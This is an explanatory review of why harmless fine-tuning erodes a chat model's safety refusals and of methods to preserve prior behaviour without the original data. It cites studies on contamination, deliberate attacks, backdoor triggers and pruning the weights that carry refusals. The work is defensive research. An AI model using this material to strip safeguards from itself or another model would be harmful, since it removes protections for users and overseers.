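# Preserving a model's prior values during fine-tuning when the original data is unavailable

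## What can fine-tuning erase, and what can be done without the original data?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it does a particular job better. It is a common way to adapt a general chat model to a company's products, a medical specialty or a programming language. But fine-tuning changes the same weights (the billions of numbers that determine the model's output) that the model uses for everything else, so a model that learns a new job can get worse at old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or just forgetting. In a chat model, it can affect general skills, instruction following, refusals of harmful requests, and the values the model expresses when people ask it for advice.

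The usual remedy is to mix some of the old training examples in with the new ones, but most people who fine-tune a model don't have the old examples. Several kinds of methods try to work without them, and these differ considerably in how much they protect and in their drawbacks.

Thomson Reuters, the legal and news publisher, began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, which saves compute by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the originals fixed. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that the models improved on the target tasks while other capabilities deteriorated. The firm now starts from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and puts it through continued pretraining and several later stages of training.

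That is an ambitious programme. Kulp (2026) reports in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that many firms are trying out open-weight models, though these are still far from the norm in business. A more modest firm would download the chat version of such a model, turn its manuals and case files into a few thousand question-and-answer pairs, and run a single training job. It would then have its own data and the aligned checkpoint (the weights as the developer released them), but not the original data (the examples and human judgements from which the model first learned to behave as it does).

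### How a chat model comes by its behaviour

The developer first pretrains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The Allen Institute for AI used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, its family of open models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The model learns most of its information at this stage, including much that its developer doesn't want it to reveal. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the failings of a model at this point: stereotypes, invented facts, leaks of private information, and ready answers about illegal activities.

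Alignment training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains the model first on good answers, then on judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chat model to get high scores from the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Refusals come mostly from this stage, which is short. Post-training took about nine of the roughly 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues report for their 32-billion-parameter model.

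Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest of these techniques, and the one our modest firm would most likely use. It trains the model to imitate fixed example answers. If x is a question, y the answer the firm wants, and θ stands for all the weights, SFT looks for the weights that minimise

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y | x)

where the sum runs over the firm's examples and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y. That probability is a product over tokens, so its logarithm splits into one term per token. A token to which the model gives a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, and one at 90% adds only 0.1. Each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the total. Nothing in the formula refers to any prompt outside the firm's data. A change that makes answers about contracts slightly likelier and halves the refusal rate on harmful requests counts as pure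 improvement.

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a reward model or a program scores them, and the update makes the better ones more likely. "On-policy" means that the answers come from the model in its current state, not from a file. Olmo 3's final stage uses this method, often with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a maths answer is correct or whether code runs. On-policy training mostly changes how often a model gives answers it already produces some of the time, whereas SFT can pull it toward text it would almost never have written. However, a firm with a folder of documents usually has no reward model or program to score the answers.

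### Harmless data and the loss of refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on public instruction datasets that were not designed to do harm. They tested each model before and after with 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories prohibited by the companies' usage policies, and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, the share of answers with the most harmful grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset, raised the shares somewhat less, to 12.1% and 23.9%.

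Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, while extra passes through the data did not reliably do so. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others. When Qi and colleagues added 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca run, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 22.1%, still four times its starting rate. The examples came from a public dataset rather than OpenAI's own alignment data, and the team suggests that imitating refusals may not restore what RLHF had instilled.

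Both models are old now, but the direction of the result still holds. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The model's rate of unsafe answers on one test set rose from 10.5% to 21.5% after 3,000 steps and 22.9% after 7,000. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) even calls the effect a structural property of fine-tuning, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also treats it as established.

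The size of the damage is much less certain. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that existing benign datasets did comparatively modest damage to small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the average rate of unsafe answers after ordinary fine-tuning ranged from under 1% for OLMo 2 to 46% for a Mistral model whose alignment was weak to begin with. A firm therefore can't infer its own model's loss from another group's results.

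Wang and colleagues raise a second doubt because content moderation flags examples in some of the supposedly benign datasets. Some of the damage that the literature attributes to harmless data may therefore come from mild contamination. These two possible causes deserve separate treatment, and both differ from an attack.

Harmless fine-tuning data contains only examples the firm would be happy to publish. Accidentally contaminated data also includes a few bad ones, such as dangerous advice from a customer-support log. Contamination can make a model answer far more harmful requests, though the size of the effect depends on the task. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 2 model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, after which it answered 6.2% of harmful requests. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, it answered 78.3%. Training on maths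 problems produced a rate of 66.0% with clean data and 76.7% with contaminated data. The team had aligned the base model themselves, using 10,000 examples, so its refusals were probably more fragile than those of a commercial release. Besides weakening refusals, contamination can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behaviour across unrelated topics.

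Deliberate attacks do even more damage. Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses above 90%, and Wang and colleagues show that even data with no harmful content can badly weaken refusals if someone designs it to. Much of the research tests methods against such attackers, but a firm acting in good faith doesn't face them, so a method that fails those tests may still work well for the firm.

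### How to tell what has survived

The most common measure is the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer. Papers often call it the attack success rate or harmful score, even when no attack is involved. Definitions vary. Qi and colleagues count only answers given the worst possible grade, one of Wang and colleagues' measures counts any answer without a refusal phrase, and Fang and colleagues use a separate classifier model to decide. The same rate can therefore mean different things in different studies, so before-and-after comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies.

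A model can score perfectly on that measure by refusing everything, so over-refusal needs its own test. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench consist of harmless requests that look harmful, like a question about how to kill a computer process. Alssum and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on contaminated data for a coding task. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model wrongly refused only 0.9% of harmless requests of this kind, but it answered 86.9% of the harmful ones. Lisa, a method that adds safety examples during fine-tuning, cut the harmful-response rate to 1.2% but raised wrongful refusals to 23.5%. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on who the users are.

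Other tests cover the rest of the prior behaviour. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. General benchmarks like MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, test knowledge and reasoning. To test values, researchers give the model survey questions or moral dilemmas and compare its answers before and after fine-tuning. But Fang and colleagues and Alssum and colleagues report little beyond refusals and accuracy on the new task, so results presented as evidence about alignment often cover only refusals.

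These numbers should be reported alongside accuracy on the new task, because a method can preserve a model's earlier behaviour simply by limiting what it learns. With Gemma-2B, a small Google model, Lisa cut the harmful-response rate from 78.8% to 0.6%. But accuracy on the new task, solving maths problems, was only 21.0%, compared with 30.4% after plain fine-tuning.

None of these tests measures how far the model's behaviour has moved overall. For that, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

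KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

The sum runs over the possible answers a, and the result is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The order of P and Q matters. Suppose the old model refused a certain harmful request 95% of the time and the fine-tuned one refuses it 60% of the time, and treat "refuse" and "comply" as the only two answers. Then:

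- From old to new: 0.95 ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.40) = 0.33 nats
- From new to old: 0.60 ln(0.60/0.95) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.05) = 0.56 nats

The divergence from old to new weights each answer by how often the old model gave it, so it grows when the new model stops doing something the old one did. The divergence from new to old weights each answer by how often the new model gives it, so it grows when the new model often does something the old one rarely did. Here, that is compliance, which is now eight times as frequent. If the new model never refused, the divergence from old to new would be infinite, while the divergence from new to old would be about 3.0 nats.

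Real answers have far too many possible texts to sum over, so practitioners estimate the divergence from samples. The old-to-new direction uses samples from the old model, and the new-to-old direction uses samples from the new one, as on-policy training does. Either estimate depends on the prompts used. A model can closely match its predecessor on questions about contracts but differ greatly from it on questions about explosives.

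### Why the original data is missing

Developers seldom release the original training data. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) classifies models by what their developers publish as of October 2026, and Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large 3 all have open weights but closed data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes the high-profile open developers as "quite opaque".

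The share of downloads going to models with available training data has also fallen. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, it dropped from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Some of that fall probably reflects a change in what people download, since small text-encoding models, rather than chat models, dominated in 2022. The 2025 figure is therefore the relevant one for a firm choosing a chat model today. Even that figure may well overstate how often alignment data is available, because it covers training data in general.

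Zingg and colleagues give several reasons for keeping training data secret. Training sets can contain copyrighted or personal material, and publishing them lets anyone search for it, which raises the legal risk. Data from human annotators raises ethical problems. Owners of proprietary data are unlikely to agree to its release.

Even if a developer released all its training materials, a firm could not rehearse every stage of training through simple replay. It could mix the SFT examples into its own data, since they are text. Preference training leaves pairs of answers, labeled to show which was preferred, and perhaps a reward model. Reinforcement learning leaves prompts and a scoring procedure, but the model learned from answers it wrote during training. To rehearse these last two stages, the firm would have to run them again in some form alongside its own SFT job.

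There are exceptions. Zingg and colleagues list thirteen model families as fully transparent, though some have gaps. Among the thirteen are the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. The OLMo series is the most open. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) came with weights, training data, code and thousands of intermediate checkpoints, and Ettinger and colleagues published separate datasets for the SFT, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of Olmo 3. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this openness to follow OLMo and Apertus models stage by stage through post-training. These models are valuable for research on forgetting because a team can test a substitute for the original data against the original data itself. Of the four models Fang and colleagues used in their experiments, only OLMo 2 allowed that comparison.

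### Three grades of data access

Methods for preserving prior behaviour fall into three groups according to the data they need. Strictly data-free methods use only the aligned checkpoint and the new task's data. The second group also uses proxy data, which stands in for the original data and can be public prompts or text generated by the model itself. The third needs a stored sample of the original data. Most techniques have versions in more than one group.

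| Method | Strictly data-free | With proxy data | With stored original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing: train only some of the weights | Choose the frozen layers in advance | Run harmful and harmless prompts to find the layers that matter | Not needed |
| LoRA: train a small addition to fixed weights | Standard form | Not needed | Not needed |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC): penalise changes to important weights | Only if all weights count equally | Estimate importance on public or model-written text | Estimate importance on the original data, as in the original design |
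| KL penalty: penalise distance from the old model's outputs | Apply it to the new task's prompts | Apply it to public or model-written prompts | Apply it to the original prompts |
| Replay: mix in examples of old behaviour | Impossible | Use public or model-written examples | Use the original examples |
| Distillation: match the old checkpoint's outputs | Match them on the new task's prompts | Match them on public or model-written prompts | Match them on stored prompts |
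| Merging: combine old and new weights after training | Use a fixed mix | Choose the mix with safety test prompts | Not needed |

Two similar methods in the study by Alssum and colleagues fall into different grades because only one needs alignment data. Learning without Forgetting trains the new model to reproduce the old one's internal state on the new task's own inputs, so it is strictly data-free. Dark Experience Replay trains the new model to match the old one's outputs on a stored buffer of harmful prompts and refusals from the alignment data. In the main experiments, the buffer for the maths task held only 250 examples, but our firm has none. A-GEM and Refresh Learning, also compared in the study, need the same kind of buffer.

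Alssum and colleagues group EWC with methods that don't require stored data from the earlier task, which is true during fine-tuning. But EWC relies on Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the model's outputs react to a change in each weight, and this has to be computed beforehand on examples of the old behaviour. The developer who aligned the model can compute it and then discard the examples, but a later customer without them can use EWC only if the developer publishes the estimate along with the weights.

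Merging can also require the weights of the base model from before alignment. MagMax, the version that Alssum and colleagues test, compares the aligned and fine-tuned weights with those base weights. The comparison needs no data, but developers don't always release the base model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B has no public base model.

Many methods called "data-free" belong in the middle grade. The label usually means that the method needs no original data because the model generates the replacement, as in the GR-SAP method of Fang and colleagues. Somebody still has to decide which topics the model should write about, and often has to filter or correct the results, and these choices affect which behaviours survive. If they ask only for refusals, the model's tact with a grieving customer or its even-handedness about an election gets no direct rehearsal. Strictly data-free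 methods need no list of topics, but they also provide no examples of the old behaviour to check the model against, except where the new task's data happens to elicit it.

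## Why does harmless new data erode earlier behaviour?

Harmless new data erodes earlier behaviour partly because nothing in the SFT loss protects that behaviour. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model has billions of weights, and most small changes to them should leave any one behaviour intact.

A direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights. Suppose that refusals depend on d directions in a model with n weights. If fine-tuning pushes the model in a random direction, then on average a fraction d/n of the squared movement falls along those d directions, as Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. With 1,000 such directions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in eight million.

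Real fine-tuning does far more damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes, or 25 updates at their batch size. The harmful-response rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, while the MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the harmful-response rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, and the MMLU score fell by less than five points. This was an aggressive training setup, and Fang and colleagues saw a much smaller rise over thousands of steps on maths problems. Still, the changes clearly aren't random with respect to refusals, which is what the other explanations are meant to account for.

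### Refusals that rest on a few words

A model chooses each token based on those before it, so an answer that starts with an apology will most likely continue as a refusal, while one that starts with "Sure" will most likely go on to help. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, and finds most of the effect of safety training in these first few tokens. Instruction data like Alpaca teaches a model to start answering straight away, so on this view it could undo a refusal without changing much else. The paper proposes a fine-tuning loss that limits how far the probabilities of the early tokens can move.

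An experiment by Guo and colleagues gives this some support. They made two further versions of Llama, one with 256 extra safety examples and one with about 10,000, and neither answered any of the harmful test requests. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the first answered 85.7% of the harmful requests and the second 59.6%. When the team began every answer with a fixed refusal phrase, without changing the weights, the rates fell to 34.9% and 2.1%. The opening words therefore had a large effect, but they did not fully restore refusals, especially in the version with less safety training.

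Shallowness also depends on how the developer trained the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses unsafe text at each position in an answer. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a curriculum that trained the model in stages. A customer can't redo that training, but the difference is a reason to be careful about applying results on one model's refusals to another's.

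A model's refusal may be shallow even when its recognition of harm persists well into a harmful answer. Researchers can test for this recognition in the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this state separates harmful from harmless answers more clearly as an answer gets longer, if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the state there.

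### Is the signal lost, or only overruled?

Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves this signal in place but breaks its connection to the refusal. Their first evidence comes from Fisher information. In the original Llama model, the single most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity of refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions, so the sensitivity of refusals was more concentrated. After training on 100 harmless examples, the peak sensitivity in the last layer's output weights had risen 11.2-fold for refusals and about 1.2-fold for science answers.

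The logit lens can show how a model processes a harmful request. It converts the hidden state after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still climbed through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant words climbed earlier and ended higher.

The team also copied hidden states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because after that layer the model only rescales the state and converts it into token scores, so copying the state there carries over nearly everything by construction.

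The ease of repair is more persuasive. Ten safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to 0% after the 100-example run, and 50 were enough after a 5,000-example run. Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch what counts as harmful, but they could teach it to refuse anything that looks suspicious. The general benchmarks the team used to check the repaired models (MMLU, BoolQ and ARC-Easy) do not measure over-refusal.

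Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, think that the signal itself suffers. They identify a small set of directions in the hidden state that carry refusal in the aligned model, which they call a refusal cone, and follow them through training. These are directions in the model's activity, not in its weights. In one standard fine-tuning run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
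| Alignment of harmful requests with the old refusal directions (1 = full) | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Drift of the refusal directions themselves (0 = none) | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Share of the task's push on the hidden state that falls along those directions | 12% | 46% |
| Harmful-response rate | 7% | 41% |

The paper's main analysis uses ten harmful training examples, so it is more relevant to contamination than to harmless data. But the behaviour also deteriorates without harmful examples. After LoRA training on medical questions, the same model answered 33% to 38% of harmful requests, depending on the test set.

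RefusalGuard, the method that Asif and Amiri propose, also provides a test of whether movement along the refusal directions causes the loss of refusals or merely accompanies it. The method freezes the model, trains small edits to its hidden states, and penalises the part of each edit that lies along those directions. The harmful-response rate was 41% without the penalty and 12% with a moderate one, while the score on ordinary tasks fell only from 78.1% to 77.2%. Since the two runs differ only in the penalty, movement along these directions probably causes much of the loss. On the medical questions, RefusalGuard kept the harmful-response rate at or below 5.2%, and its accuracy was 1.7 points lower than LoRA's.

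The two accounts are partly compatible, because a signal can rotate somewhat from its old direction and still be readable with the logit lens. But they disagree about where the damage is worst. Asif and Amiri find it around layer 16, but they report only layers 8 to 24 of a 32-layer model, so they could have missed a larger change near the output.

### A pull back toward pretraining

Drift could have a preferred destination. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a fine-tuned model tends to revert to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a compressor: the better it predicts a dataset, the fewer bits it needs to store it. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and γ₁ and γ₂ measures of how badly the model compresses each. When a little new data arrives,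 in an amount l relative to D₂, their theorem gives

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with k = |D₁| / |D₂|

The symbol Θ means "of the same order as". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. However, the theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets jointly, while a firm's training run contains only the new one.

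Ji and colleagues trained small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer but deteriorated faster before levelling off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. These experiments show reversion under data that, unlike a set of contract questions, opposes the alignment training.

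*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that reversion is not the whole explanation. Models whose behaviour had returned to its starting point still gave their earlier fine-tuning data a higher probability than the base model did, and the gap generally grew with the amount of that earlier training. The paper accepts that its findings are compatible with elasticity, but a pull toward pretraining alone would not produce this gap.

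*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that better pretraining did not make models more resistant to emergent misalignment, although it might be expected to help if models revert to their pretrained behaviour.

### Which harmless examples do the damage

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* studies elasticity in a setting closer to the firm's, because its training data is harmless. The researchers scored each example in Dolly by its gradient norm, which measures how strongly the example would change the model's weights, and then trained models on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 2.1% of harmful requests. It answered 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on a random selection, and 5.8% after training on examples near the median gradient norm. The three selections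 ranked in the same order for Llama 3.1.

The worst examples looked innocuous. They were mostly short-answer tasks, such as classification, with answers averaging 11.5 tokens, against 54.6 in the middle group. A chat model usually writes a paragraph, so it assigns a low probability to a one-word answer. The average loss on these examples was 5.23 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.5%, compared with 10% for the middle group. Models trained on them also ended up closer to the pretrained model, by KL divergence, than those trained on the middle group. That fits elasticity, although some of the shift may just be the loss of a chatty style.

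The resulting method is simple. For each batch, it discards examples with unusually high or low loss, computes gradients for the rest, and keeps the fifth of the batch nearest the median gradient. The team tested it with LoRA on four tasks in succession. The harmful-response rates are averages over all four stages, and the task scores are averages over the last three:

| Model | Harmful-response rate, all data | Random fifth | Selected fifth | Task score, all data | Task score, selected fifth |
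|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 59.1% | 60.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% | 58.1% |

Training on a random fifth of the data is the fairer comparison, since training on less data already does less harm. Selecting examples still helps a good deal, but takes about 51% more computation. Capping the size of every gradient barely helped on Qwen2.5 (31.2%), which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the steps. A KL penalty did little for any of the three models, and EWC helped Qwen2.5 (17.4%) much more than Llama (40.2%).

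However, a firm can't assume that the remaining examples are safe once it has removed the worst ones. Guo and colleagues ranked harmless examples by the direction of their gradients instead, and trained on the 100 that conflicted least with safety. In the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, this cut the harmful-response rate from 83.0% to 54.2%. Across all their versions, the rate never fell below 52%.

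### Why an early check can mislead

Springer and colleagues offer another answer to the puzzle of why fine-tuning finds the sensitive directions at all. It may start out avoiding them and then curve toward them. Let g be the gradient of the new task at the start, H the matrix describing how that gradient changes as the weights move, and t the training time. The movement of the weights is then approximately

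−t·g + (t²/2)·H·g

If g has no component along the sensitive directions, the first term does not harm refusals, but the second term can still have a component along those directions. If it does, movement along them grows as t². The damage grows as the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴, and doubling the training time would multiply it by sixteen. If this held for a whole run, a safety check a tenth of the way through would measure one ten-thousandth of the final damage.

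The theorem covers only the early part of training and assumes that the aligned model is already ideal. The experiments test other parts of the theory, confirming that a few directions dominate the sensitivity of refusals and that a score for overlap with those directions separates most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones under full fine-tuning. The score does not work well for LoRA. The experiments don't trace damage over time, and the time courses reported elsewhere look different. In the run that Asif and Amiri tracked, the harmful-response rate was 7%, 11%, 17%, 23%, 31% and 41% at checkpoints 0, 100, 200, 400, 700 and 1,000, with no sign of acceleration. Fang and colleagues' maths run had nearly levelled off by step 3,000. These results don't refute the theorem, which concerns a different quantity from harmful-response rates, but the fourth-power law remains a conjecture about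 real runs. A firm should still test the final model, however good the first checkpoint looked.

### What each explanation predicts

If the only trouble is that the loss ignores old behaviour, then putting that behaviour back into the loss should be enough. Replay would do this, and so would distillation or a KL penalty, provided that the prompts elicit the behaviour in question. (In Springer and colleagues' model, the damage to refusals is exactly the old-to-new KL divergence on the relevant prompts.)

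If refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens of a response, holding those tokens steady should preserve most refusals with little effort. It would presumably do little for traits that show up over a whole answer, such as even-handedness. The work on internal damage suggests protecting particular parts of the network, but Guo and colleagues' results point to the last layers and Asif and Amiri's to the middle ones. Freezing the wrong part would somewhat limit the model's ability to learn and add little safety.

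Elasticity predicts that any limit on the weights will only delay the loss, and that lasting protection requires examples of the old behaviour in the training mix, especially for large models. The curvature theory predicts that safeguards computed once from the aligned checkpoint, such as EWC's importance estimates, will become less effective unless they are updated during training. A result from Guo and colleagues fits both predictions. With LoRA, Llama's harmful-response rate was 2.4% after training on 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

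## Does freezing part of the network protect what was learned earlier?

Freezing is the most literal way to keep old behaviour: find the weights that produce it and stop training from changing them. An ordinary training step moves each weight w in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Freezing adds a switch, m:

w_new = w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, and m is 0 for a frozen weight and 1 for any other. The procedure has three steps:

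1. Choose the layers or individual weights to protect.
2. Set their gradients to zero at every training step, and exempt them from weight decay, which would otherwise shrink them anyway.
3. Train the remaining weights on the new data as usual.

Freezing layers requires no second model in memory, and if the frozen layers are the first ones in the network, it also speeds up training, because the computer can stop calculating gradients when it reaches them. Freezing a weight is the extreme case of penalizing changes to it. LoRA freezes all the original weights but adds new ones that can alter the output of any layer.

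### Choosing what to freeze

A firm could freeze the first half of the layers without looking at any data. Most researchers try to choose what they freeze more precisely, and to do that they need prompts that elicit the behaviour they want to protect.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model's hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts, layer by layer. The two sets look alike in the early layers and begin to diverge somewhere in the middle. To find the exact boundaries of the safety layers, the paper then scales the weights of candidate layers up or down and checks whether over-refusal changes, on the assumption that it will if those layers matter for safety.

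Other methods score smaller pieces of the network. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave each weight the score

|w · ∂L/∂w|

averaged over a set of harmful requests paired with refusals. The score estimates how much the loss on those refusals would change if the weight were set to zero. Many high-scoring weights turned out to matter for everything the model does, and removing them ruined its general abilities too. The team therefore discarded any weight that also scored highly on harmless instructions. What remained was about 3% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Removing those raised the harmful-response rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

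A third approach, similar to Guo and colleagues' copying experiment, needs both a damaged model and the aligned one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, copied the aligned model's hidden state into the damaged model at one layer at a time, for the prompt and every token of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying at layer 12 (counting from zero) restored refusals to at most 5% of harmful requests, while copying at layer 15 restored them to between 77% and 91%. The damage therefore seems to happen by layer 15, which suggests protecting the layers up to about that point. Asif and Amiri found the worst damage to the same model around layer 16.

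These freezing methods need proxy data, but not the original data. The published methods use about a hundred to two thousand prompts, which a firm can get from publicly available AI safety datasets. The choice of prompts also determines which behavior the freeze is meant to protect. For example, requests about fraud and weapons are used to locate a region of the network involved in refusals.

The choice of prompts matters even within refusals. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran each of four published selection methods on ten safety datasets and measured how much the ten resulting regions overlapped. They divided the number of components in all ten regions by the number in at least one, so identical regions would score 1.

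For three of the methods, the overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell to 0.37 or less when the team removed components that also mattered for harmless instructions. These figures show more agreement than they might appear to, because they measure what ten regions have in common. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost nothing, whereas regions of that size chosen by Wei and colleagues' score had an overlap of 0.29. The regions do seem to share a core, but their edges depend on the data. For scores on individual weights, prompts about similar kinds of harm tended to pick out more similar regions.

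Li and colleagues confirmed the first step of the fourth method, the search for safety layers. Across ten datasets, harmful and harmless prompts consistently diverged in the middle layers. They could not reproduce the second step, which did not give them a unique set of layers across three datasets. A firm that wants to freeze the safety layers can therefore find roughly where they are, but shouldn't put much trust in the exact boundaries.

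### The case for freezing

Safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT) freezes a model's safety layers and trains every other layer in full. The frozen band is narrow, spanning five to nine layers in the four small chat models for which the paper reports it. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it runs from layer 6 to layer 12 of 32. SPPFT largely preserved refusals where full fine-tuning destroyed them. The tests included ordinary instruction data and backdoor data, which trains a model to misbehave when a particular trigger appears.

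Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, but with much smaller pieces of the network: single rows and columns of the weight matrices. The ones they identified as safety neurons make up less than 1% of all parameters. Their fine-tuning method separates these from the "foundation neurons" that the model uses for all kinds of queries, so that training on a new task is less likely to disturb both at once. They too report that safety survived fine-tuning while performance on the new task held up.

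The two papers disagree about the location, however. Zhao and colleagues place the safety neurons mainly in the first several layers, not the middle. They also found that each language has its own safety neurons, with little overlap. If that is right, a firm that uses English prompts to choose which weights to freeze may fail to protect refusals in Spanish.

### An early negative result

Wei and colleagues had already tried freezing in 2024, with less success. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless examples from Alpaca and froze the weights with the highest safety scores. The harmful-response rates were:

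| Share of all weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped only when there were ten training examples, and even then it made a large difference only when it covered more than half of the weights in the whole network, not of the small safety-critical set. Some of the improvement may come from training less of the model.

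Deleting 3% of the weights destroyed the model's refusals, but freezing far more than 3% during fine-tuning didn't preserve them. This complicates the idea that a small region is responsible for refusals. The two results are compatible because a region can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old mechanism.

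### Six models with their early layers frozen

Lee and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly, on six chat models from four families. For each model, they used the copying experiment to find the depth at which refusals could be recovered, froze every layer up to that depth, and trained the rest with LoRA on 100 harmful examples. They did this three times per model and tested the trained models on 100 harmful requests.

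They scored the answers in two ways. The first looked for an explicit refusal phrase near the start of a fluent answer. The second used Llama-Guard, a separate model from Meta that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. Ranges cover the three runs:

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals before training | Refusals after, with freezing | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
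| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

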